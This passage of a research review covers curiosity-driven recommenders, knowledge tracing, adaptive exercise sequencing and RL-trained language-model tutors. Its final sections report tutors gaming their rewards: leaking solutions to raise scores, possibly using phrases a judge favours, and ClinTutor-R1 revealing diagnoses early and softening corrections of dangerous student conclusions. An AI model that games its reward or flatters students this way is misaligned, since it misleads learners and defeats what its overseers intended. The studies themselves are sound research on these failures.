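The researchers then modelled each player's choices using accuracy and the absolute value of learning progress. For more than 70% of players, a model with both fitted better than a model with only one. Among players guided mainly by progress, 64% mastered all three families, compared with 35% of players drawn mainly to whatever they got wrong, who spent more time on the random family. However, the researchers did not assign players to these strategies, and people who learn quickly have more progress to follow.

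A smaller experiment gives similar results with the signed formula. In *Contributions of expected learning progress and perceptual novelty to curiosity-driven exploration*, Poli, Meyer and colleagues (2022) had 55 students play hide-and-seek with three cartoon characters. Students guessed where a character would emerge from behind a hedge, with no reward for good guesses, and could switch characters whenever they liked. They tended to stay with a character while their errors were shrinking. When they switched, they favoured characters with whom they could expect more progress, but they favoured less familiar characters even more strongly. The preference for novelty weakened as the game went on.

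People also explore for reasons unrelated to progress. In *The effects of task difficulty, novelty and the size of the search* (Baranes, Oudeyer and Gottlieb, 2014), 52 adults chose freely among short games in which they pressed a key as dots crossed a line. Most of them tried the hardest game, even when it was so fast that players caught only about 10% of the dots. Baranes and colleagues suggest that the players wanted to know the full range of what was available. Someone who opens a lecture on quantum field theory may likewise just be looking around, in which case recommending ten more would be a mistake.

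### Memory for answers people wanted

The evidence that curiosity helps memory comes mostly from experiments with trivia questions. People rate how curious they are about each answer, see the answers and later try to recall them. *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment by Gruber and colleagues (2014) in which people recalled more of the answers they had been curious about, on both immediate and delayed tests. The result repeated a finding by Kang and colleagues (2009).

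Gruber and colleagues also showed participants unrelated faces while they waited for the answers. People remembered the faces better when they were waiting for an answer they really wanted. If this worked for ordinary lessons, a teacher could present a dull but useful fact just before an exciting answer, but the evidence is mixed. *Broad brain networks support curiosity-motivated incidental learning of naturalistic dynamic stimuli* cites several studies in which curiosity improved memory for unrelated information. *States of epistemic curiosity interfere with memory for incidental scholastic facts*, however, found that curiosity impaired memory for unrelated school facts. Perhaps people waiting for one fact have little attention left for another.

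Even the main result is weaker evidence than it appears, because nobody assigned people to be curious. A football fan will be more curious than other people about who won the 1966 World Cup's Golden Boot, and will also find the answer easier to remember because it fits with other things they know. Their curiosity may add little to how well they remember it. Better evidence would come from making some people more curious about a fact than others and then testing them all. *Lighting the wick in the candle of learning* reports that asking people to predict an answer before they see it makes them more curious. A video could easily pause for a guess, although guessing may also help memory in ways that don't depend on curiosity.

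### Whether effort puts people off

One argument for filling a feed with short clips and instant answers is that users avoid effort. In three experiments with a total of 419 adults, again using trivia questions, *More Time and Effort, Same Curiosity* (Liquin, 2026) found that people did avoid effort but were just as curious about answers that required more of it.

In the first experiment, participants had to press a key either 15 or 60 times to see each answer, and they knew the number when they rated their curiosity. The average ratings were 3.53 out of 7 for answers that took 15 presses and 3.56 for those that took 60. The data were 133 times more likely if effort had no effect on curiosity than if it had one.

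The second experiment let some participants skip questions. They continued to the answer for 4.9 out of 10 easy questions and 4.1 out of 10 laborious ones. Curiosity made a much bigger difference than effort. Participants continued 5% of the time when they had given a question the lowest curiosity rating and 83% of the time when they had given it the highest.

In the third, participants had to solve a word puzzle within nine seconds or miss the answer. Those who had to attempt every puzzle were about as curious before hard puzzles (4.17) as before easy ones (4.18), although participants solved only 42% of the hard puzzles they tried, compared with 95% of the easy ones.

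A platform that treats every skip as a lack of interest will underestimate what its users want to know. Someone who scrolls past a 40-minute lecture on the Black Death may be just as curious about it as someone who watches a one-minute clip. The platform could offer that person a shorter version, or a button to save the lecture for the weekend, before treating the skip as a lack of interest in history.

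But Liquin's tasks had nothing to do with the questions, and the extra key presses took only about eight seconds. Pressing a key 60 times is like filling in a sign-up form before a lesson, and designers should remove that kind of effort where they can. Working through a difficult proof is different because learners may take the effort as a sign of slow progress, which Liquin expects could lower curiosity. The experiments also didn't test what people remembered.

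### A recommender built on curiosity

Li and Tuzhilin (2026), in *When Does a Recommendation Spark Curiosity?*, turned the information-gap theory into a formula that a recommender can use. It has three components:

- The information gap, g, is the distance between an item and what the viewer currently knows.
- The surrounding context, f, is how much the viewer already knows about similar items, on a scale from 0 to 1.
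- The reference gap, τ, is the size of gap the viewer has got used to, with recent items counting most.

The formula is

curiosity = f × exp(−(g − τ(1 − f))² / 2σ²)

where σ controls how fast curiosity drops as the gap moves away from its ideal size, τ(1 − f). The ideal gap is smaller for people who know the subject well. A film scholar may be fascinated by two directors' versions of the same scene, while a newcomer needs a bigger contrast to notice anything worth asking about.

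Suppose τ is 4 and σ is 1.2, and consider a documentary with a gap of 2. A viewer who knows nothing related (f = 0) gets a score of 0. A viewer with a little background (f = 0.2) gets 0.12, and one with a fair amount (f = 0.5) gets 0.50. An expert (f = 0.8) gets 0.49, but would get 0.80 for something closer to what they already know, with a gap of 0.8.

The system has no direct information about what users know, only their viewing history, and Li and Tuzhilin trained its measure of the gap to predict clicks. It would therefore treat an astronomer who uses the app only for cookery as knowing nothing about stars, and someone who slept through ten videos about black holes as well informed.

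Li and Tuzhilin first compared the formula with the curiosity that 283 people reported about 15 film recommendations each. The correlation was 0.64 using the gap sizes they had built into the choice of films, and 0.60 when software calculated the gaps, as a real recommender must. Three existing measures, based on ideas such as unexpectedness, had correlations between 0.59 and 0.61, so the new formula had no clear advantage in practice with its standard settings. The peak in curiosity gave the theory better support because, as the formula predicts, it came at a smaller gap for films on more familiar ground (1.87 against 2.80).

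They then tested a simplified version on one of Asia's largest video platforms. For a month in 2021, software randomly gave 516,201 users either the existing recommendations or a ranking that combined the existing score with the curiosity score. The new ranking raised all three of the outcomes measured:

| Outcome | Gain per recommendation |
|---|---|
| Viewer clicked | 2.75 percentage points |
| Viewer finished the video | 1.97 percentage points |
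| Time spent watching | 0.71 minutes |

The gain in viewing time is hard to reconcile with the gain in clicks. Videos on the platform last about three minutes on average, so 2.75 extra clicks per 100 recommendations should add around 8 minutes of viewing, but the reported gain is 71 minutes. The rest would have to come from people choosing much longer videos or watching more of the ones they would have clicked anyway.

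Users with longer viewing histories gained more, which fits the idea that curiosity needs background knowledge. The ranking seems to have suited older people less, as its effect on clicks was nearly 14 points lower among users over 60 than among users who hadn't given their age.

The new ranking increased engagement in the experiment, and the platform has since adopted it. It is less clear that curiosity was the reason, because no group got a feed that simply had more variety, which might have produced some of the same gains. The experiment also didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether viewers knew more at the end of the month. The prayer app's trial is a reason not to assume that they did, since the recommendations that produced the most sessions there also produced the lowest mastery.

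### Headlines that hold back the answer

Publishers can create an information gap without offering much information. Li and Tuzhilin mention headlines that leave out the key fact of a story so that readers will click to find it. Compare two invented headlines for the same article:

- "This common credit card habit could cost you thousands"
- "Paying only the minimum on your credit card could cost you thousands"

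According to the information-gap theory, the first headline is very good because it should make more people curious. Most readers have a credit card, so they know enough to notice the gap, and they can think of several habits the headline might mean.

A headline that withholds the main point may get more clicks than one that states it and still teach fewer people. Suppose 1,000 people see each headline, and 80 click on the first and 30 on the second. The second tells all 1,000 readers the main point before anyone clicks, while the first tells at most 80. A platform that compared clicks would choose the first headline, and its data wouldn't show what the other 920 people missed.

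People who click on the first headline have wondered about the answer, and the trivia experiments suggest that they may remember it better as a result. A good teacher similarly asks a question before explaining something. But the trivia experiments gave people a short, clear answer within seconds. An article that buries its answer under twelve paragraphs, or has none, gives readers nothing to remember.

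Liquin's puzzle experiment suggests why such headlines keep attracting clicks. People were just as curious when they had less than an even chance of getting the answer, so doubting that an article will answer the question its headline raises may not reduce readers' curiosity. The headlines get clicks immediately. Disappointed readers may eventually leave, as Facebook found with clickbait, but that can take months.

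### When curiosity is a sign of learning

Curiosity is most likely to lead to learning when the user knows enough to understand the answer, the item gives that answer, and the answer is worth knowing. An example is someone halfway through a course on the French Revolution who wonders why the king tried to flee. When a video promises to reveal a celebrity's secret but delays it until the last ten seconds, curiosity mainly keeps people watching.

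Clicks look the same in both cases. Exercise software can distinguish the two cases using its records of answers, and some tutoring programs already use learning progress to choose the next activity. A general feed would need to ask delayed questions like those described earlier.

The platform could then multiply the share of people who open an item by the share of those who learn its main point. Suppose that 1,000 people see a plainly titled video on compound interest. If 40 open it and 15% of them learn the point, it has taught 6 people. If 100 open a more intriguing video but only 3% of them learn anything, it has taught 3. If a title that makes people curious also drew 100 viewers to the first video, and they learned as much as the original 40, it would teach 15. They might not, because people who need a teaser may be less interested in the subject, so the platform should test the new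 title against the old one by comparing how many people learn the point out of everyone shown each title.

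## Choosing the next exercise from an estimate of what the learner knows

Exercise software can estimate what each student knows from their right and wrong answers, then use that estimate to choose the next exercise. Some methods need only a few lines of arithmetic, while the newest use language models to analyse students' conversations and code.

### Knowledge tracing

Knowledge tracing means estimating from a learner's answers the probability that they have mastered a skill. Albert Corbett and John Anderson published the best-known version in 1994. It treats a skill as either mastered or not, and it needs four numbers:

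- the current probability that the student has mastered the skill
- the slip rate, which is the chance that a student who has mastered it still gets a question wrong
- the guess rate, which is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it gets a question right
- the learning rate, which is the chance that one more exercise turns a student who hasn't mastered it into one who has

Suppose the software puts a student's mastery of adding fractions at 0.40, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.15. The student then gets a question right. That could happen through mastery (0.40 × 0.90 = 0.36) or through a lucky guess (0.60 × 0.20 = 0.12). The new estimate is the share that comes from mastery:

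0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75

The practice may also have taught the student the skill if they didn't already have it, so the software adds 15% of the remaining 0.25, which brings the estimate to 0.79.

| Event | Estimate before | After the answer | After the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Second answer also right | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| First answer wrong instead | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.22 |

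Many programs keep setting questions on a skill until the estimate reaches 0.95 and then move on, so this student would finish after two right answers. The result depends heavily on the guess rate. If it were 0.40 instead of 0.20, the same two answers would give an estimate of only 0.84.

Developers usually set the four numbers to the values that make a large set of past answers most likely. The standard version does not account for forgetting. If a student's estimate reaches 0.95 in June and they don't open the program again until September, it will still be 0.95.

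### Timing reviews before people forget

Flashcard apps model forgetting directly. A common formula for the chance that someone still remembers a word is

p = 2^(−t/h)

where t is the number of days since they last reviewed it and h is the half-life, the number of days it takes for the chance to fall to 50%. With a half-life of 4 days, the chance is 71% after two days, 50% after four and 25% after eight. An app that wants to bring each word back when the chance has dropped to 80% would schedule this one after about 1.3 days. This approach, in which the gaps between reviews grow as memory gets stronger, is known as spaced repetition.

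Nobody can observe a half-life, so the app has to predict it from the learner's history with the word. A simple version might be

log₂ h = 0.5 + 1.0 × (right answers) − 0.5 × (wrong answers)

After two right answers and one wrong one, the formula gives log₂ h = 2, or a half-life of 4 days. Another right answer would double it to 8 days. To find the weights, developers predict p for every past review and compare it with what happened, counting 1 if the learner remembered and 0 if not. If someone remembers a word when the formula predicted 0.5, the squared error is 0.25. They then adjust the weights until the total squared error over all reviews is as small as possible. Researchers at the language app Duolingo published a method of this kind, called half-life regression, in 2016.

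In a 2019 review of experiments on automated sequencing, an optimised schedule beat the alternatives in 11 of the 14 experiments with flashcard-style tasks. The psychologist Richard Atkinson tested an early version in 1972 by teaching students German vocabulary. His model treated each word as unknown, temporarily known or permanently known, and the program always picked the word most likely to become permanently known. Students with this schedule did 108% better than students who got words in random order, and students who chose their own words did 53% better than the random group.

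Random order is easy to beat, but some later trials used harder comparisons. In 2014, Robert Lindsey and colleagues tested a personalised schedule against one in which students studied vocabulary in blocks and another that spaced it out the same way for everyone. But researchers have seldom compared these models with the simple rules in ordinary flashcard software, such as moving a card to a pile that is reviewed less often after each right answer.

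A sound theory of memory seems to matter at least as much as a large dataset. Two flashcard experiments that found no benefit used a model that didn't account for forgetting, so it had no basis for spacing words over time. In another experiment, a schedule based on how quickly people answered beat Atkinson's model, although its designers hadn't fitted it to any data.

Flashcards are also an unusually easy case. Each review is a delayed test taken without help, so the app's data are close to a measure of what it is supposed to improve. Learning the German for "chair" also has little effect on learning the German for "table", so the app can treat each word separately. In most school mathematics, practice exercises are not delayed, unassisted tests, and learning one skill affects learning others.

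### Giving more of what the student is getting better at

Knowledge tracing needs good values for its four numbers, and the right values differ between students. Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013) point out in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems* that a single student rarely provides enough answers to estimate so many quantities, so developers tend to use one set of values for everyone. They instead built a tutor that needs no model of the student and uses learning progress, the change in accuracy described earlier, to choose exercises.

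Their method treats the choice of exercise as a multi-armed bandit problem. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits") that pay out at different, unknown rates. The gambler has to spend some money trying all the machines and the rest on whichever seems best. Here the machines are types of exercise and the payout is learning progress. The tutor repeats these steps:

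1. After each answer, it works out the student's learning progress on that type of exercise, r.
2. It updates a running score for the exercise type, w, to β × w + η × r, where β controls how much the past counts and η how much the new result counts.
3. It picks the next exercise at random, giving higher-scoring types a better chance but reserving a fraction γ of its choices for trying all types equally.

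In an invented example, a child answers one of four questions about giving change correctly, then three of the next four, so progress, r, is 0.75 − 0.25, or 0.50. If the old score, w, was 0.20 and both β and η are 0.5, the new score is 0.35. The other two exercise types have scores of 0.10 and 0.05, so giving change has 70% of the total. With γ at 0.2, its chance of coming next is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 / 3, or 63%. When the child starts getting every question right, progress falls to zero and the tutor gradually moves on.

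On its own, this method could jump between exercises that are far too easy and far too hard. A teacher therefore draws a map of which exercises must come before others, and the tutor chooses only among those the student has unlocked.

Clement and colleagues tested the method with 400 children aged seven and eight in and around Bordeaux, who practised arithmetic by buying objects and giving change on a screen. One group got exercises from the bandit, another from a second algorithm that also estimated their skills, and a third in a fixed order designed by an expert. A fourth group didn't use the software. The bandit group did better than the fixed-order group on the hardest type of exercise, giving change for two objects, reaching an average level of 1.05 in 40 minutes compared with 0.14. But on the easiest type, buying one object, the bandit group reached level 2.79 compared with 5.42 for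 the fixed-order group.

These levels show which exercises children succeeded at, but the software decided which exercises they saw, so a child couldn't succeed at a level that never appeared. The trial included tests before and after, but Clement and colleagues used them only to compare children who had the software with children who didn't. Those with the software learned more, but that comparison provides little evidence about the best order of exercises.

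In *Improved Performances and Motivation in Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, Clément, Sauzéon and colleagues (2024) tested 265 children over four sessions in two weeks. Average scores rose from 6.74 to 9.38 out of 20 when a bandit algorithm chose the exercises, and from 6.83 to 8.36 when the exercises came in a fixed order. The bandit's extra gain was about one mark, on a second test that used the same kinds of question with new numbers. Children took that test at the end of the last session, so the trial did not measure whether the difference lasted.

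This trial also let some children choose the objects in their exercises, which didn't affect the difficulty. Choice seemed to increase learning with the bandit and reduce it with the fixed order. This pattern was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049), so it would be a mistake to design a product around it yet.

### How often optimised sequences beat simple ones

A bandit is a simple form of reinforcement learning, the name for methods that learn which actions bring the most reward over time. People have used such methods to order lessons since 1962, when Richard Smallwood tested one on students for his doctoral thesis. The 2019 review found about 40 experiments that compared an optimised sequence with something else. In 21 of them, the optimised sequence beat every alternative. Four found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no clear difference,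 and in one the optimised sequence did worse.

Success depended on what the software was choosing. It did best when choosing flashcards. In another ten experiments, it chose between types of activity, such as showing a worked solution or asking the student to solve the problem. Four of those ten found a general benefit and four found a benefit for weaker students. But when the software had to order topics that build on one another, as in fractions or algebra, no experiment found that it beat all the alternatives. Most people mean this kind of ordering when they talk about a personalised curriculum.

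One reason is probably the lack of theory. Psychologists know a good deal about how spacing affects memory and when beginners benefit from worked solutions, but they have no equally general rule for when a student should move from number lines to equivalent fractions. Without one, the software has to learn from data how topics are connected, and a few hundred students may not provide enough.

Weak comparisons also make the results look better. Of the 24 experiments that the review counts as showing some benefit, 17 compared the optimised sequence only with a random order or with other methods that had no record of working well. About a third of the review's other experiments had such weak comparisons. Random order can be reasonable for flashcards, because it spreads them out fairly evenly, but few teachers would choose it for algebra.

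Designers can also place too much confidence in a model. Several teams simulated students with the same model they had used to choose the sequence of exercises, so the sequence looked excellent in simulation. Real students gained nothing from it. In one of the reviewers' own studies, several different models of learning predicted that a new sequence in a fractions tutor would beat the existing one, but the experiment found no difference. The students in the experiment were quite unlike those in the earlier data, and the problems came in a different order.

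Trials since the review have continued to give mixed results. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, by Chung, Zhang and colleagues, lists several. A method based on deep neural networks did no better than an easy-to-hard order among 212 undergraduates, while another beat a random order among 180. Among about 1,900 pupils aged 10 to 12 in Belize, a personalised program improved English but not mathematics. The list isn't a systematic update, because it came partly from searches by language models and leaves out most subjects other than science and mathematics. But it suggests that easy-to-hard order is still a serious competitor.

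### The Taipei trial

Chung and colleagues ran one of the largest tests of exercise order alone. Students at ten high schools in Taipei took a five-month course in the programming language Python. They all had the same videos, bank of practice problems and GPT-4o chatbot, which was instructed not to give away answers. Software randomly assigned each student to a fixed order, from easy to hard within each of the ten modules, or an adaptive order. Each module had 40 problems, and students usually had to solve 15. Everyone had to do at least two medium, two hard and two very hard ones.

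Ordinary knowledge tracing wouldn't have worked here, because a record of right and wrong answers would have shown very little about who understood the material. Students could resubmit their code until it passed, so they all got the right answer eventually, but they almost never got it on the first try, often because of a missing bracket.

The adaptive system instead counted meaningful attempts. A language model compared each version of a student's code with the previous one and ignored changes that only fixed a typo or the spacing. This count explained 14% of the variation in students' results, compared with 8% for the raw number of submissions. Another language model scored the student's chats, giving higher scores for asking what a command does than for asking for the answer. The chat scores, solving times and other records from earlier modules helped predict whether the student would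 be a fast or slow learner in the next module.

The system represents a student's hidden knowledge by the effort they would need to solve a standard problem, measured in meaningful attempts. Each student has a starting effort, a lowest effort that they approach with practice (c) and a learning speed (τ). After a problem of difficulty a, from 0 for easy to 3 for very hard, the effort becomes

new effort = c + (old effort − c) × e^(−τ(1.2 + a))

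For a student who starts at 6 attempts, has a lowest effort of 2 and learns at a speed of 0.2, the formula gives an effort of 5.1 after an easy problem and 3.7 after a very hard one. The model therefore assumes that harder problems teach more. It also assumes that every problem teaches something and that students never forget.

The system doesn't know a new student's starting effort, lowest effort or speed, so it keeps a list of candidate combinations taken from earlier students and gives each a probability. When the student solves a problem, candidates that predicted roughly the right number of attempts become more probable. Suppose there are two equally likely candidates, a fast learner who would need 4 attempts on average and a slow one who would need 8. If the student needs 5, the probability that the student is a fast learner rises to 63%. This works like knowledge tracing, but with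 more than two possible states and a count of attempts instead of a right or wrong answer.

To choose the next problem, the system simulates 50 possible futures for each of the four difficulty levels, looking ten problems ahead, and picks the level with the highest average total reward. It repeats this after every problem.

The reward depends on whether a problem's difficulty suits the student and does not use exam marks. Chung and colleagues used a small pilot to set the thresholds at which a student should move up from easy to medium, hard and very hard problems. The system gets 1 point for a problem at the level they consider right and loses a quarter of a point for each level the problem is too high or too low.

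#### What happened in the exam

At the end of the course, students took a two-hour exam on paper, without devices. The adaptive-order group averaged about 35 out of 100 and the fixed-order group about 32, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations.

That analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 students who enrolled. As planned, the researchers excluded 94 students who didn't take the exam and 29 suspected of cheating. They also excluded 154 final-year students because delays meant the adaptive system started a month late for them, about halfway through their shorter course. The reason is sensible, but they hadn't planned this exclusion in advance. With those students included, the estimated effect falls to about 0.11 SD and is no longer statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

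The gain was 0.22 SD among students who described themselves as new to Python or beginners, and 0.01 SD among those with more experience. A fixed order may waste less of an experienced student's time, or those students may already have known much of the material. The difference between the groups was uncertain (p = 0.066), so the trial suggests but doesn't establish that beginners benefit more.

Chung and colleagues equate 0.15 SD with six to nine months of schooling, because students in high-performing countries gain roughly 0.2 to 0.3 SD in a year. That would be remarkable for a five-month optional course, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that the conversion was "not a perfect estimate". The yearly figure is for broad school skills, and there is little reason to expect a first course in Python to follow the same scale. The students were also volunteers, many of them highly motivated,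 and the certificate could help them get into university.

The trial can't show which part of the system helped, because the adaptive group got all of it and the other group got a fixed order. In the researchers' simulations, the most elaborate parts added little. The full system earned an average reward of 0.942 per problem, compared with 0.935 without the language-model signals in its starting estimates, 0.931 when it planned one problem ahead instead of ten, and 0.578 for the fixed order. The reward measures how well each method matched the researchers' idea of the right difficulty, not how much students learned, but these results suggest that a much simpler adaptive system might do nearly as well.

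#### Did extra practice cause the gain?

Students in both groups solved almost the same number of problems, but those with the adaptive order spent about three minutes longer on each and made more attempts. They practised for around an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the other group, according to The Hechinger Report. Chung and colleagues conclude that the adaptive order worked mainly by keeping students engaged.

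Their evidence is a mediation analysis, which tries to split an effect into the part that passes through some intermediate step and the part that doesn't:

indirect effect = (effect of the adaptive order on practice time) × (gain in exam score that goes with extra practice time)

In one version of the calculation, the adaptive order added 173 seconds per problem, and each extra minute per problem was associated with an exam score about 0.08 SD higher, which gives an effect of 0.23 SD through time. The main version gives about 0.19 SD through time or 0.15 SD through attempts. The total effect in that analysis was 0.16 SD, so time appears to account for more than all of the gain, and attempts for nearly all of it.

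Only the first number in the product comes from the random assignment. Students who spent longer on each problem may have been more motivated to begin with, like the pupils who answered the most questions on Medly. If half of the 0.08 SD per minute reflects motivation, the extra time accounts for 0.12 SD instead of 0.23.

The analysis adjusts for factors such as parents' education and students' stated reasons for taking the course, but these are rough measures of how hard someone will work. Chung and colleagues calculated that a correlation of about 0.3 between the unmeasured causes of practice time and those of exam scores would be enough to explain the result away. They call this correlation moderate and say that the estimates aren't necessarily causal. Differences in determination could plausibly produce a correlation of that size.

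The adaptive group also got somewhat harder problems on average, and hard problems take longer. Students may have learned from the harder problems themselves, with the extra time as a side effect. The researchers found no clear benefit from harder problems in their pilot, where difficulty was random, but that check used only 28 students, far too few to rule one out.

A school would want to know whether the adaptive order teaches more per hour. If a student practises twice as long for three or four extra marks, they might have gained as much from another set of problems in the fixed order. A trial could test this by giving the fixed-order group enough extra problems to fill the same time. Even if the two groups then scored the same, the adaptive order would still have some value, because students chose to practise longer without having to do more problems.

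### What the software maximises

None of these systems directly maximises what students will know later. Each maximises a number that its designers hope will go with learning.

| Method | What the software maximises | How it could do well without lasting learning |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge tracing | Estimated probability of mastery | A student gets questions right by copying hints |
| Spaced repetition | Predicted recall of each card | A learner recognises the card but can't use the word in a sentence |
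| Learning-progress bandit | Recent rise in right answers | A child gets used to dragging coins across the screen |
| Taipei system | Match between difficulty and estimated skill | The model credits the student with progress after every problem |

An estimate of knowledge is a better proxy for learning than a click, because it comes from answers to questions on the subject. But it is still a proxy, and it depends on a model of how students learn. If that model were wrong, the Taipei system could earn nearly the maximum reward while teaching very little. The evidence that the system did help students comes from the exam.

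A tutoring program's choices depend partly on what its model of the student leaves out. In *PedagoReLearn*, Hallmark (2026) trained a program to choose between teaching, quizzing and reviewing for a simulated student who never forgets. The program gained a point for each correct quiz answer and lost one for each step. It brought the simulated student to mastery in about 25 steps instead of 37, using quizzes for 36% to 39% of its steps and reviews for about 30%. The tilt towards quizzes is slight, and the experiment included no real students. Even so, a program has no reason to schedule reviews for a student who can't forget, and standard knowledge tracing also leaves out forgetting.

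Designers can bring the reward closer to the goal by basing it on a real test. *Reinforcement Learning for the Adaptive Scheduling of Educational Activities* describes a system for online courses that needed no skill labels or earlier data about the course. According to *Optimizing Representations and Policies for Question Sequencing using Reinforcement Learning*, the reward was based on the difference between a learner's test scores before and after the course. The system compared well with two other ways of assigning activities on learning gains, number of assignments and dropout taken together. However, a whole course yields only one reward per learner, while knowledge tracing can update its estimate after every question.

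A company that uses knowledge tracing can check its estimates without changing the reward. With the slip and guess rates in the fractions example, a student at 0.95 should get the next question right about 87% of the time (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20). The company could give students who reached 0.95 a few new questions two weeks later, with the hints turned off. If they get only 60% right, the software has been moving them on too soon, even if its estimates predicted their next answer well during the lesson.

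## Training language-model tutors to teach

Besides choosing exercises, a language-model tutor has to reply when a student gets stuck, and its reply may contain the whole solution. Developers can instruct the model to give hints instead, as they did for one group in the Turkish trial, but they can't specify the right response to every student in advance. Several research groups have therefore trained tutors through conversations with simulated students, which are models that play the learner, and rewarded the conversations that went well.

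### Why a helpful model gives the answer

*The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) gives two reasons why language models make poor tutors by default. Much of the text they first learn from consists of questions followed by answers. Developers then train them on ratings of single replies, which favour whatever is most useful straight away. A tutor's question such as "What have you tried so far?" may help only several messages later, so it tends to get a lower rating than a full solution.

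Training models to copy human tutors is only a partial fix. Models trained on tutoring transcripts tend to get worse at solving problems themselves. Human tutors also give away much of the solution. In one set of real tutoring conversations, about 29% of their moves were telling students answers or solving the problem with them.

Some researchers have rewarded individual replies for their likely effect on the student. *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained to prefer replies that met a teaching rubric and that a knowledge-tracing model predicted would lead the student to answer correctly. On predicted correctness, the trained tutor beat all the alternatives, including GPT-4o and the human tutors. But a tutor can also make a correct answer more likely by asking an easier question.

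### Rewarding a solved problem and penalising bad teaching

Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, rewarded whole conversations instead. They used one small language model as the tutor, another as the student and a third as the judge. They kept the student model fixed and trained on 10,000 problems that the student could solve alone between 1% and 60% of the time.

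The tutor had eight separate conversations with the student about each problem. After each one, the student tried the problem again several times, and the judge read the conversation. The reward was

reward = s + (p − 1) × λ

where s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct and λ is the size of the penalty. The judge model checked several times whether the tutor had leaked the answer and whether it had been helpful. If every check was passed, p was 1 and there was no penalty. If any check failed, p was 0 and the conversation lost λ. Training then made the tutor more likely to write replies like those in the best of the eight conversations.

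Suppose a tutor states the solution. The student then gets the problem right 90% of the time, but the judge rejects the conversation. In another conversation, the tutor asks guiding questions, the student gets the problem right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts the conversation. With no penalty, giving the answer earns 0.9 and teaching earns 0.6. With a penalty of λ = 0.5, giving the answer earns 0.4, while teaching still earns 0.6.

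A large penalty can make the tutor too cautious. Suppose strong hints bring the student to 70%, but the judge rejects one such conversation in five, while vague hints bring the student to 50% and the judge never rejects them. With λ at 0.5, the average reward is 0.6 for strong hints and 0.5 for vague ones. With λ at 1.5, the average for strong hints falls to 0.4, so the tutor does better by being vague.

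The results on 500 new problems show the same trade-off:

| Tutor | Rise in student's success rate | Conversations that leaked the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.3 points | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 points | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 points | 25.1% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 points | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 points | 5.4% |

Training without a penalty tripled the leaks. Even a small penalty brought them below the starting level, while the student still improved nearly three times as much as with the untrained tutor. Small differences between settings probably reflect chance, since a tutor trained with λ at 0.75 leaked less (10.6%) than one trained with λ at 1.0.

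Google's LearnLM 2.0, a model built for teaching, gave away the answer in 0.9% of conversations and scored highest for teaching style, but the simulated student's success rate rose by just 4.3 percentage points. LearnLM's hints may have taught the student little, or the student may be bad at using hints.

### Hiding the tutor's words before the test

The student in the 2025 method retook the same problem with the whole conversation in view. If the tutor had written "x = 12", the student could copy it, so the reward measured assisted performance.

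Macina and colleagues changed the test. In their system, EDUARDO, the student gets a new version of the problem, with different numbers or a different story. The software also deletes everything the tutor wrote, so the student can see only its own messages. The main part of the reward is

gain = (success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before)

A student whose score rises from 40% to 70% has a gain of 0.5, because that closes half the gap to a perfect score. If a judge finds that the tutor said something false or gave away the solution, the conversation gets a fixed penalty regardless of the gain.

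Without the penalty, the new test did not stop the tutor from giving answers. A small tutor trained without the penalty gave the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% for one trained with it. The student's gain was almost the same, at 0.23 and 0.25. Giving the answer no longer raised the tutor's reward, but without the penalty it didn't lower the reward either, so training did little to discourage it. Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, so the exact figures could change in another run.

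After training, the largest tutor asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, and supplied answers in 2.2%, down from 15.5%. But it also stopped setting independent work. A good tutor gradually withdraws help, and the benefit appears over later problems. Each training conversation covered only one problem, so the reward could not include that benefit. A student taught this way might come to depend on the tutor's questions, as the chess players came to depend on their help button.

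### PEARL's eight-part reward

A tutor called PEARL gets its reward for the quality of the teaching instead of the student's result on a test. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, had a model judge score each conversation on eight qualities:

- accuracy
- not leaking the answer
- finishing the problem
- keeping the mental load manageable
- guiding by questions
- getting students to reflect on their own thinking
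- adapting to the student
- emotional support

An unfinished conversation scores zero on all eight, because otherwise the tutor could earn points for kindness and good questions without finishing a problem.

PEARL converts each of the eight scores to the number of standard deviations above or below its average across a group of conversations about the same problem, then averages the eight results. This gives the scores roughly equal influence. If leakage scores in a group ranged from 0.1 to 0.9 and scores for adapting to the student ranged from 0.5 to 0.7, a simple average would mostly reward not leaking.

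PEARL also lowers the scores of long conversations. It first rounds each score to one of five levels, and the reduction is always too small to bring a score down to the next level. A long conversation with good questions therefore still scores higher for its questions than a short one with poor questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the model an average of 69.1 out of 100 across the eight qualities before training and 84.2 afterwards. The trained model's average was close to GPT-5.1's (85.7) but behind Gemini 3 Flash's (90.4). Its score for getting students to reflect rose most, from 37.0 to 82.6.

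The judge scored the same eight qualities used in the reward. Some of the rise in scores may therefore come from phrases that a judge recognises as good teaching, such as "How did you know to do that?", whether or not they help a student. PEARL also did better than other open tutoring systems in blind comparisons by teachers, which is some reassurance.

### How a medical tutor learned to cheat

ClinTutor-R1 teaches groups of medical students as they discuss a patient. He, Yang and colleagues (*ClinTutor-R1*, 2026) trained it on simulated ward rounds, with models playing the patient and the students. The first rewards they tried went wrong in two ways.

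One early reward emphasised whether the group reached the correct diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal it early. In a hypothetical case, the tutor might announce that the patient has a blood clot in the lung before anyone has looked at the scan. The group would then get the diagnosis right without practising how to reach it.

Other early rewards emphasised friendliness, and the tutor became too agreeable. When a student drew a dangerous conclusion, it sometimes softened or avoided the correction. This failure is worse than the first because a student could leave the session more confident in a mistake that might kill someone.

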